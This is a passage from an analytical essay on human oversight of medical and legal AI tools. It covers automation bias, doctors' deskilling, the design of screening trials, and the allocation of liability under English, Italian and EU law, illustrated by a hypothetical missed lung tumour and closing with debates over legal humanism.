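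One reason may be that these errors were fairly easy to check. A cardiologist can check whether the abnormality is in the scan report, whereas a radiologist whose software marks a faint shadow as cancer has nothing comparable to look up. However, the trial didn't test AMIE without a cardiologist, and the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists themselves, so it may leave out errors they overlooked.

### Does using AI make people worse at overseeing it?

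A reviewer who stops practising may correct fewer errors each year. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use software that marks possible polyps. It compared colonoscopies the doctors did without the software before and after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

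If the software caused the drop, that is a serious loss, because doctors who no longer spot polyps unaided are unlikely to spot the ones the software misses. But a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period. It also doesn't show whether the skill would return after a few weeks without the software.

Some evidence also points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had learned with detection software. Beginners may learn what flat polyps look like because the software repeatedly marks them, while experts may stop looking because the software does it for them. With only six endoscopists in the study, this explanation is just a guess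 worth testing.

Skill loss would also distort later comparisons between humans and AI. If doctors' unaided performance declines while they use a tool, the tool will look better by comparison even if it hasn't improved. To detect such a decline, a hospital should measure how well its doctors perform without the tool before adopting it.

### Which designs did better?

The largest success so far involved changing how much human attention each case received. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish breast screening programme to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University.

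With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The extra detection could be misleading if more cancers still appeared between screenings, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested for that in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse.

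MASAI didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). It shows that a second radiologist is often unnecessary, but because it had no group in which the software read alone, it can't show whether the first is needed. The result is still good news for new legal humanists, because a person read every mammogram and reducing the radiologists' workload apparently left the women no worse off.

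In another approach, the human and the AI first assess each case independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This method did better than conventional reading. The AI's score could not influence the radiologists' first impressions, and a low score could not clear a mammogram that either of them had flagged. However, the method gives radiologists extra work, which MASAI's design avoids.

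Pooled results also favour dividing the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that split a task between people and AI did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two performed better alone. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their positive average result could have been due to chance.

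The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but this doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Before relying on a given explanation, a hospital that wants the three national bioethics committees' "Human-in-the-Reasoning" should therefore test whether it helps doctors catch errors.

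### Green's case against oversight policies

Drawing on similar evidence, Ben Green at the University of Michigan examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk, but it allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing if it came with a written warning and didn't determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useless if the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway, and that if it changes the sentence, the court's worries about accuracy and fairness apply. His argument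 isn't quite conclusive, because a judge could use a score only as a reason to take a second look at the file. But the court had no evidence that judges use scores that way.

The bird classifier made many errors but still helped people who could correct them. Green is therefore too strict when he says that policymakers should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent overrides. His proposal handles such cases better. An agency would have to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the algorithm. Under that test, an agency could adopt a tool like the bird classifier, but not one that needs overrides nobody makes correctly.

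An agency could gather the evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting both the errors that reviewers correct and the right answers they overturn. It would have to repeat the test when the tool changes. Someone also has to monitor results across many cases. Sánchez reports that a sepsis warning model already in use in hospitals scored only 0.63 in independent testing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that its poor calibration had gone unnoticed in routine use. A doctor who sees a few sepsis cases a month could hardly have noticed it. This is a strong reason to add institutional checks to individual ones, whether or not one accepts the rest of Green's argument.

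### Accuracy and legitimacy

These experiments measure accuracy, not whether a litigant is owed a human judge. The best argument for the *riserva umana* was that someone must be able to answer for the reasons. Evidence that judges made a good tool's rulings less accurate would not refute that argument, but it would show how many errors human judgment adds. In the worked example, it adds eight or nine wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases. A tenant might accept that risk to have a judge who has listened to her, but the bus driver, who only wants to know whether he has a tumour, has little reason to.

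Green doesn't want to hand every decision to algorithms. He accepts that when a decision involves ethics and context, doing justice to an individual takes human judgment, but he doubts that people can supply that judgment by checking an algorithm's output.

Automation bias is a problem for the argument from legitimacy too, since a judge who defers to an AI's draft is little better than one who signs it unread. Deference becomes harder to detect as the tools improve, because a careful judge will agree with more of the drafts and leave the same record as one who approves everything. Anyone who defends human judges on grounds of legitimacy therefore needs evidence that they assess the drafts for themselves, and can't dismiss the experiments as being only about accuracy.

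Some of what people want from human involvement doesn't require a human to override the AI. Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, held workshops with 31 developers, pathologists, patient representatives and others about AI that checks cell samples for early signs of oesophageal cancer. One participant argued that dignity is lost if no human is responsible. Another said, "Humans should not always stay in the loop", because an overloaded health service also harms patients. But participants generally agreed that a person should tell patients about significant results such as cancer.

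## Who answers when a decision made with AI does harm?

If a decision made with AI harms someone, responsibility might fall on the professional who made the decision, the institution she works for, or the company that made the software. New legal humanism rules out holding the AI itself responsible, but it gives much less guidance on how to choose among the other three. The most common choice is the professional who signed the decision, which is often the least fair.

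### Why can't the machine answer?

Answering for harm can mean compensating the victim, explaining the decision or accepting punishment. A machine owns nothing, so the money would have to come from people or companies. It can produce an explanation but can't take responsibility for it, and it would lose nothing if a court punished it. Iong (2026) points out in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that any penalty would fall on the machine's owners, or on the public if the penalty took a useful tool out of service.

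The law treats companies as persons although they have no conscience. But a company has assets, directors whom a court can question, and shareholders who lose money when it pays damages. An AI system would have these only if somebody set them up for it.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people for harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. A robot would have been a legal person in roughly the way that a company owning a single ship is one, whether or not it had feelings or deserved rights. The suggestion wasn't binding.

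That comparison also shows how electronic personhood could shield owners from liability. Shipowners often put each vessel in a separate company so that its creditors can't reach the rest of the fleet. A hospital could likewise leave an electronic person with a small insurance policy to answer for harm done by its software. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself proposed liability rules on the basis that AI systems have no legal personality. According to Iong, no jurisdiction has adopted full electronic personhood. An insurance fund can compensate victims without electronic personhood. Some philosophers make a separate argument that an AI might deserve legal status for its own sake.

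### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
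3. So for some of what these machines do, nobody can fairly be responsible.

The first premise is plausible for blame but too strong for compensation. In many countries a dog's owner must pay for a bite she couldn't have predicted, and few people find that outrageous. The conclusion also leaves out earlier decisions. A company may not be able to predict which tumours its software will miss, but it can measure how many the software misses and decide whether to sell it.

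In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, yet much of the public discussion was about their errors.

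A clearer example may be the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had chosen to put only one person in the car to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly.

Insisting on human responsibility can turn Matthias's problem into Elish's. If the rules require a responsible human and nobody had much control, the institution will probably blame whoever was closest to the decision.

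### A missed tumour

Suppose a baker has a chest scan because of a cough. The hospital's AI tool marks nothing suspicious, and the radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and reports it clear. Fourteen months later, a second scan shows a lung tumour that has spread, and doctors looking back at the first scan find a faint shadow in the same place. The baker now has a 15% chance of surviving, down from the 60% she would have had if the radiologist had found the tumour on the first scan.

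| Defendant | What the baker must usually establish | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Carelessness that caused the harm | A careful radiologist might also have missed the shadow |
| Hospital | Carelessness by its staff, or by the hospital itself in choosing the tool or organising the work | The hospital holds most of the records |
| Manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm, but no carelessness | Even a good tool misses some tumours |

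A doctor who agrees with an AI tool that turns out to be wrong isn't automatically negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the English test, which comes from the cases *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz discusses a case in which a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, and thinks it would normally be reasonable to rely on a tool recommended by an official body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

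It would be less reasonable to use the tool outside its intended purpose, to use it on a kind of patient it had not been tested on, or to trust it over other evidence. For example, if the baker's doctor had written on the referral that she was coughing blood, an unmarked scan should not have reassured the radiologist much. Berz adds that when the disease could be fatal, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further simply because there is no intelligible reason for the tool's output.

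The baker must also show that the carelessness made a difference. With a 60% chance of survival at the first scan, she would more likely than not have lived. If that chance had been 40%, an English court would probably award her nothing for losing it, because she would more likely than not have died anyway. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25% after a delayed diagnosis. Italian courts, however, can compensate a patient for the lost chance itself.

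Causation also limits how far negligence law can enforce the *riserva umana*. Suppose the radiologist approved the scan without opening it. If the shadow was too faint for a careful radiologist to notice, looking would have changed nothing, and the baker's claim against her fails even though she exercised no judgment. A hospital or medical regulator could still discipline her.

In Italy the hospital is easier to sue than the doctor. *The New Frontiers of Socialised Medicine* (Serban and Dan, 2025) describes how Law 24 of 2017 makes clinicians liable for fault and gives the facility contractual responsibility. The baker must link her harm to her care, and the hospital must then show that it did its job properly or that something beyond its control prevented it from doing so. If the hospital pays, it can recover money from an employed doctor only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence,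 and for gross negligence the law caps the sum at three times the doctor's annual pay. English NHS hospitals normally pay for their staff's negligence too. The radiologist is therefore unlikely to be ruined financially, but she may still lose her reputation, and the moral crumple zone concerns blame at least as much as money.

The hospital may also have been careless. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that introduces an AI system because it performs better than humans. The clinic turns its doctors into "controllers" who only review the system's outputs, then gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. Soon most of them accept whatever the system suggests, a form of automation bias that the clinic's scheduling has largely caused. If the baker's radiologist had forty seconds per scan, whoever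 set that pace deserves more of the blame than she does.

The baker needs records to prove any of this. English courts can hold missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. Berz traces this to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. But in a recent medical case that Berz discusses, the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

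The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. The baker's tumour went undetected for fourteen months. Unless other rules on medical records protect the logs, the hospital could lawfully have deleted them by then, and she might not get the benefit of the doubt. Six months seems far too short a time to keep logs from any tool that looks for cancer.

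### The manufacturer and the new EU directive

Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which replaces one from 1985, is changing the rules for the baker's third claim. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the new directive largely follows the old system. The main differences Cevolani identifies, updated rules for digital products and easier proof, would both benefit the baker.

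Manufacturers were already liable for defective products even when they were not at fault, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The recitals to the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) settle this. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, does not count as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled this way in 2021, in the case of a woman who injured her skin by following a newspaper's bad advice about horseradish. I doubt that a manufacturer could avoid liability by arguing that its tool only supplies information, because the baker's complaint is about how the software functions.

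She still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A missed tumour doesn't prove that, because nobody is entitled to expect a tool to find every tumour. Italy's draft decree implementing the directive, printed in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026), lists circumstances courts must consider, including the product's instructions, the effects of its continuing to learn after sale and, for a product meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so.

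Suppose the instructions state, correctly, that the tool finds 92 out of 100 tumours of this size. The baker's tumour was probably one of the eight it misses, and she has a weak case. Her case is much stronger if the tool finds only 70 out of 100 on the type of scanner her hospital uses and the manufacturer gave no warning of this.

She can't find this out without the manufacturer's test data. Under the new rules, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

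The draft also lets courts presume things that an injured person would struggle to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that fits the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
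- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the baker need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these. The last one seems most useful in countries where civil courts demand near certainty, and it may add little where a claimant already wins by showing that her version is more likely than not.

Some of the draft's other rules reduce the risk of a crumple zone. The manufacturer must compensate the baker in full even if a third party, such as the radiologist, also contributed to the harm, though it can then try to recover a share from the others. Any agreement that limits its liability to the injured person is void, so a notice that the tool is "for decision support only" and that the doctor bears all responsibility would not defeat the claim. The manufacturer could still argue that the radiologist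 was the only cause of the harm, for instance if she never looked at the tool's output.

A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This closes much of Matthias's gap, since a company may have to pay for the behaviour of a system that changed in ways it didn't foresee. Some of the gap remains, because the manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control.

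A hospital can also count as a manufacturer. The draft's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that retrains the tool on its own scans might therefore be liable even if it wasn't at fault. A public hospital probably wouldn't be exempt, because the directive's recitals include products made for publicly funded services.

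All this protects patients much better than litigants. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial loss. The roofer who settled for too little because of a bad prediction couldn't use the directive against the company that sold the tool. He would have to sue his lawyer for negligence or find another claim against the company under national law.

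The baker may not be able to use it either. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarizes it as applying only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If the manufacturer put the tool on the market in 2025, the old rules still apply. In Italy, the cabinet gave the draft decree preliminary approval on 4 August 2026, and three days later the government sent it to parliament for an opinion. It then still needed the cabinet's final approval.

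### The directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault, such as those against the radiologist and the hospital. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

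The baker has lost less than one might think, because the proposal's recitals left out cases in which a person considers an AI's advice and then acts, on the ground that the harm can be traced to that person in the usual way. Berz criticises this because doctors can't easily understand or question opaque advice. So even the law meant to deal with fault and AI would have treated a radiologist who agrees with a tool as an ordinary decision-maker. Her case and the hospital's remain matters of national law.

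### A correct warning that the radiologist overrules

In the reverse case, the tool correctly marks the shadow, but the radiologist thinks it is an old scar and reports the scan clear. The manufacturer presumably owes nothing, because its product worked. Whether the radiologist and the hospital owe anything depends on whether she was careless to overrule a tool with a better record than hers.

Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at a diagnostic task, malpractice law will require their use. Berz replies that better statistical performance alone does not give doctors a duty to use a tool or defer to it. A tool that beats the average radiologist may not beat a particular radiologist. Its accuracy may have been measured on patients unlike the baker, and a good overall record can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions.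 Doctors also have to give reasons for what they do, and the fact that a tool is usually right is not a reason specific to the patient being treated.

In her account, a duty to follow a tool's advice can arise only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and it is transparent at two stages:

- *Pre-deployment transparency* means that before using the tool, the doctor can learn what it is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly.
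- *Post-deployment interpretability* means that with each output, she can find out in clinical terms why the tool produced it. For a suspected tumour, the screen might show which features raised the risk, such as size and growth, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data.

Even when a tool meets all of these conditions, a doctor may depart from its advice if she can justify doing so for the particular patient. Berz writes about systems that detect patterns in data and does not cover generative AI.

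The first stage is easier to defend than the second. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and refusing to use a well-tested drug for that reason would have been careless. Berz answers that drug approval gives doctors a kind of assurance that AI approval does not yet provide. That is a good reason to demand better tests, but those belong to the first stage. Giorgetti and colleagues also note that an explanation of one output only approximates what an opaque system did, so it can mislead. The most useful part of the second stage is probably the warning that a patient is unlike the training data, because the doctor can then judge whether the test results apply to that patient.

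A duty to defer is also different from a duty to check. Berz gives the example of routine mammograms for a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, it flags 9 with cancer and about 89 without, so a flagged woman has only about a 9% chance of having cancer. If the tool's warnings about lung scans were equally unreliable, the radiologist would be right to think the baker probably had no tumour.

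But a 9% chance of cancer is easily enough to justify another test. Suppose the price and inconvenience of a follow-up scan are together as bad for the baker as losing €300, and finding the tumour late is as bad as losing €200,000. Skipping the scan is then equivalent to an average loss of €18,000. English courts don't use a formula like this, but Berz says they weigh the same considerations. She cites a case in which even a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient. So a radiologist who disbelieves the warning may still be negligent if she does nothing about it.

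Serban and Dan want doctors to record the AI's output and justify any departure from it. This gives doctors an incentive to agree with the AI, just as lawyers have an incentive to accept a tool's advice if their firm requires a memo only when they reject it. Berz wants doctors to document how they accepted, modified or set aside the output, which is fairer because they must also give a reason when they agree.

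### Does the AI share the decision?

Berz regards the doctor as the decision-maker and the AI as an aid. Giorgetti and colleagues describe systems that recommend a diagnosis or treatment as "co-decision makers". They argue that an X-ray or a heart trace only captures the patient's condition, and the doctor does the reasoning. A decision-support system combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that the doctor could follow without further reasoning. Since the decision comes from both the doctor and the system, it seems unreasonable to make the doctor bear all the liability.

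The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on the premise. A consultant's letter also combines the patient's data with medical knowledge, and the doctor who receives it can follow it without much thought. If the letter is wrong, part of the liability may pass to the consultant. Software can't be liable, so its share has to go to the manufacturer or the hospital. A court can assign that share directly by asking who made a defective tool or gave the radiologist only forty seconds.

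Dividing responsibility by how much each party contributed could also reward inattention. Giorgetti and colleagues say that a person's share of responsibility grows with their involvement. Taken alone, that would favour a radiologist who barely glanced at the scan over one who studied it and made an honest mistake. The first radiologist's share should also depend on why she was barely involved. It should shrink if the hospital's schedule prevented her from looking properly, and grow if she had ten minutes and spent them on her phone.

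The practical disagreement is smaller than the vocabulary suggests. Neither Berz nor Giorgetti and colleagues propose that the AI should pay. Berz, too, wants to move part of the burden from individual doctors to the institutions that design, approve and endorse AI systems. Giorgetti and colleagues want hospitals to give doctors training and enough time, so that they don't become what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", held liable for a machine's mistakes.

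### Should responsibility follow control, benefit or professional status?

Responsibility based on control is the fairest in principle, because it falls on those who could have prevented the harm. Berz asks which party had material control over the risk and was best placed to monitor it. But developers, the people who adapt a model, the hospital and the radiologist may each control part of the risk. A hospital can also give someone only nominal control by providing an override button but no time to use it.

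Basing responsibility on benefit avoids untangling all this. Iong proposes that whoever deploys a fully autonomous clinical system should be liable for the harm it does, regardless of fault, and should carry insurance. Those who gain efficiency or profit from the system would then bear its risks. But for systems that assist a doctor, Iong keeps the main liability with the treating doctor, which would give a hospital a reason to keep a doctor involved to take the liability. The clinic with the "controllers" nominally uses an assistive system, so its doctors would be mainly liable even though they have almost no influence on the result.

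Liability without fault can also discourage hospitals from using good tools. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 20 tumours a year, 5 of them through carelessness, and the hospital pays for those 5. An autonomous system would miss only 10, but under Iong's rule the hospital would pay for all 10, twice as many as before. A legislature could avoid this by compensating every patient whose tumour is missed, whether or not AI was used, though that would cost more.

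Without such a scheme, some patients will get nothing. If the tool was as good as anyone could expect and the radiologist was careful, the baker has no claim for fault or for a defect. Patients were in the same position when careful doctors missed tumours without AI. Berz points out that whether this is a "liability gap" depends on when one thinks people should receive compensation. She suggests that no-fault schemes might make sense in defined areas where tracing responsibility is systematically impracticable.

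New legal humanists most often assign responsibility by professional status. Maffei makes the judge solely responsible for a ruling, and Italy's Law 132 does the same for officials in public administration. The advantage is that the baker knows on the first day whom to ask. But this approach also produces crumple zones, because a person keeps her status, and the responsibility that comes with it, even when she loses control of the decision.

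I think the principle fits best with dividing responsibility. The professional should have to explain the decision, because she was supposed to judge the case. Compensation should come from whoever controlled the risk or, if nobody can work out who that was, from the organisation that benefited from the tool. Only those who actually had control should be blamed or punished. This division still retains responsibility, since an organisation can hold it as well as a person can, but the principle would have to drop the word "solely".

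Italian law already makes a similar division for judges. Someone harmed by a judge's gross negligence sues the state, which can recover a limited sum from the judge in the worst cases. The judge must still give reasons for the ruling under her own name.

Making the professional explain herself can also show who else is at fault. If the baker asks the radiologist why she reported the scan clear, and she truthfully answers that she had forty seconds to read it and the tool had marked nothing, her answer is evidence against the hospital.

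## Is putting the human at the centre of law a sound foundation?

Humanism supports most of the rules that new legal humanists want, but so do less ambitious ideas. It gives less support than its defenders think to the strictest rule, that a human must judge even if a machine would judge as well. This is partly because "law exists for human persons" can mean either that law should protect human lives or that humans should be in control. A welfare office whose software pays every claimant correctly protects people without anyone controlling the awards, and a police state can be run entirely by humans without protecting people.

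### Hybrids

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, object to two assumptions they find in digital humanism: that humanity is a uniform group with a single set of values, and that humans rank above both machines and other living things. Their view is posthumanist, but in a milder sense than the one Pérez Luño gives the term. They want to stop treating humans as separate from their tools, but don't want to replace the human species.

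Their main example comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who asked whether guns kill people or people do. Latour thought that the person and the gun act together, as a combination he calls a hybrid, and that this combination can form a purpose neither had before. Someone who only meant to frighten a neighbour may decide to shoot once he has a gun in his hand. Latour therefore rejected both the view that the gun turns its owner into a killer and the view that it is a neutral tool in the hands of someone who was a killer all along.

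A judge who uses drafting software is also a hybrid in this sense. Under pressure to finish forty cases, she and the software produce an eviction that nobody has thought about. She would have read the tenant's file if she had been working without the software, which has no power to evict anyone by itself. Explaining the eviction therefore requires looking at the judge, the software and the court's schedule together.

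Buongiorno and Chiaramonte think the law can deal with hybrids because law is itself a technique. It can attach a duty to whatever unit is useful, as it does with companies, without first finding a human who intended the result. They draw on Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which matches three kinds of risk with three remedies:

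| Risk | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A system acts unpredictably on someone's behalf | A roofer's purchasing software orders 4,000 slates instead of 400 | The roofer, as if an employee had placed the order |
| Human and software contributions are too intertwined to separate | A doctor and a diagnostic tool reach a wrong answer together | The enterprise behind the pair |
| Many systems interact and nobody can trace the cause | Trading programs set off a market crash | A collective fund |

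None of these remedies requires proof that a human controlled the outcome. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte also quote the Italian jurist Pasquale Femia, who calls it "misguided humanism" to pretend that a human did what an intelligent machine did. This pretence can leave victims without compensation, because the human they have to sue may not have been at fault.

This is a good objection to making one professional solely responsible, but a weaker one to retaining responsibility, because people and organisations still pay under all three remedies. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte go further, arguing that a robot that decides autonomously must also be accountable, and that this fits the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons. Even then, somebody else would have to provide the money for which the robot was accountable.

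They would keep much of humanism, including rights, freedom, self-determination and dignity. They also want humans to keep supervising machines, partly so that people can't disown the results. But they reject the idea that these values are good simply because they are human, and they want people to examine where the values came from and whom they have benefited. Freedom, for example, has also been used as a slogan for leaving technology companies unregulated.

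*The Restless Mind and the Faceless Sovereign* (De Lucia, 2026), an essay on generative AI, humanism and the human subject, contains a good reply to the talk of hybrids. De Lucia discusses "continuism", the view that bacteria, plants, animals, humans and AI all belong to one framework of cognition. He cites the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who accepts that human thought depends on bodies and tools but denies that this makes everything involved comparable or equally vulnerable. If the judge and her software get the tenancy case wrong, the tenant may lose her home and the judge her reputation, but as far as anyone knows the software loses nothing.

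Buongiorno and Chiaramonte could accept most of this. They explicitly reject "flat" theories that give humans and objects the same role. But the reply shows that a hybrid is more useful for explaining a bad decision than for working out who it wronged.

### A foundation that constitutions have already chosen

In *Diritto e tendenze anti-antropocentriche (e anti-umanistiche) dell'AI. Una riflessione*, Donadoni (2025), an Italian lawyer with a doctorate in bioethics, defends the human being as the foundation of legal regulation. He objects to tendencies he calls *anti*-anthropocentric, such as treating people as a reserve of data for the market or reducing a person to a flow of information. He doesn't object to views he calls *non*-anthropocentric, such as support for the rights of animals or rivers, which usually add to the list of things that matter.

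He also puts fully automated judgment in this category, for two reasons. It takes away the distinctive human capacity to decide freely and responsibly about other people and to give reasons for the decision. It also lets something non-human determine a person's future. Neither reason quite shows why the tenant needs a human judge. The first describes a loss to judges. The second comes closer, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a decision is worse because a human didn't make it.

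Donadoni adds that humans can make exceptions and surprise us, whereas algorithms follow the statistics. He compares this to evolution, which depends on DNA copying errors, about three per cell division. The comparison doesn't help him much. Most useful mutations spread because natural selection removes the harmful ones over many generations, and a tenant who loses her home through a judge's error can't wait that long.

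His legal argument is better. Constitutions such as Italy's are built around the person, and he says he means the values in existing law, not a natural law above it. A lawyer who relies on those values doesn't have to prove that humans are special, because the constitution already puts them first. Anyone who wants a different order has to argue for changing the constitution. But this foundation is only as permanent as the constitution, and it gives people in countries that have chosen differently no reason to put humans first.

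Donadoni wants to update the legal idea of a person without abandoning it. He describes a person as "osmotic", meaning that the physical and digital sides of a life constantly affect each other and can't be separated. On this view, the woman whose credit score led a bank to refuse her a loan had only one identity, and the score in the agency's database affected it. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte similarly say that humans and technology shape each other, though they draw the opposite conclusion about humanism from Donadoni's. A court could use either account to explain why a false score wrongs the woman herself.

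### Who has counted as human?

The anticolonial objection is that people who appeal to "humanity" have often used the word to exclude others. Critical Legal Thinking's *For a Humanities of Resistance* (2010) traces this back to Rome, where *humanitas* distinguished educated Romans from barbarians. In 1550 Charles V of Spain called a council at Valladolid to consider how the Spanish should treat the people they had conquered in Mexico. The philosopher Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that the Spanish were as far above the Mexicans as men are above monkeys. Bartolomé de las Casas, a bishop, replied that all the peoples of the world are human because they are rational. But he saw the Mexicans as potential Christians, and he condemned Turks and Moors as barbarian outcasts.

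The French Declaration of 1789 stated that all men are born free and equal but placed sovereignty in the nation, so in practice a person needed to be a citizen to enjoy the rights of man. Critical Legal Thinking adds that even among citizens, the people who really benefited were well-off white men, and doubts that extending rights will ever remove this inequality.

This matters for the *riserva umana* because "human judges" have also been a narrower group than the words suggest. Italy did not let women become judges until 1963, and some of the men who drafted its constitution doubted that women had the temperament for it. For much of its history, then, a rule that protects human judgment has protected the judgment of certain men over everyone else's.

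The distinction between humans and citizens also persists. The AI Act requires a second check on a face match, but EU or national law may waive it in four fields. Three of these are migration, border control and asylum, where most of the people affected are foreigners.

The best reply is that excluded people have used the idea of universal humanity against those who excluded them. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and their leaders took up the French Revolution's language of liberty and equality. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 but restored it in 1802, so the universal principle was not enough to prevent slavery's return. But without such a principle, it is hard to say why restoring slavery was wrong, except that the enslaved objected.

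In *The Outsider Within. Anticolonial Critiques of Humanity and the Cosmopolitan Vision*, Davison‐Vecchione and Carreira da Silva (2025) find this kind of reply in Léopold Senghor, the poet who became Senegal's first president. When he came to Paris from a French colony, he learned that "humanity" only partly included him. He concluded that Europeans had described their own strengths, above all analytical reason, as if they were the whole of human nature. He wanted a "civilisation of the universal" to which every culture would contribute, and he urged colonised peoples to assimilate what was useful without being assimilated themselves. His humanism didn't put man above nature, so it also partly answers Buongiorno and Chiaramonte.

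Senghor is an imperfect model. Davison‐Vecchione and Carreira da Silva report criticism that he attributed a single essence to all Black Africans, and that he wrote about freedom but led a repressive one-party state. His case suggests that a better definition of humanity needs to come with a way for the people it covers to challenge those who apply it.

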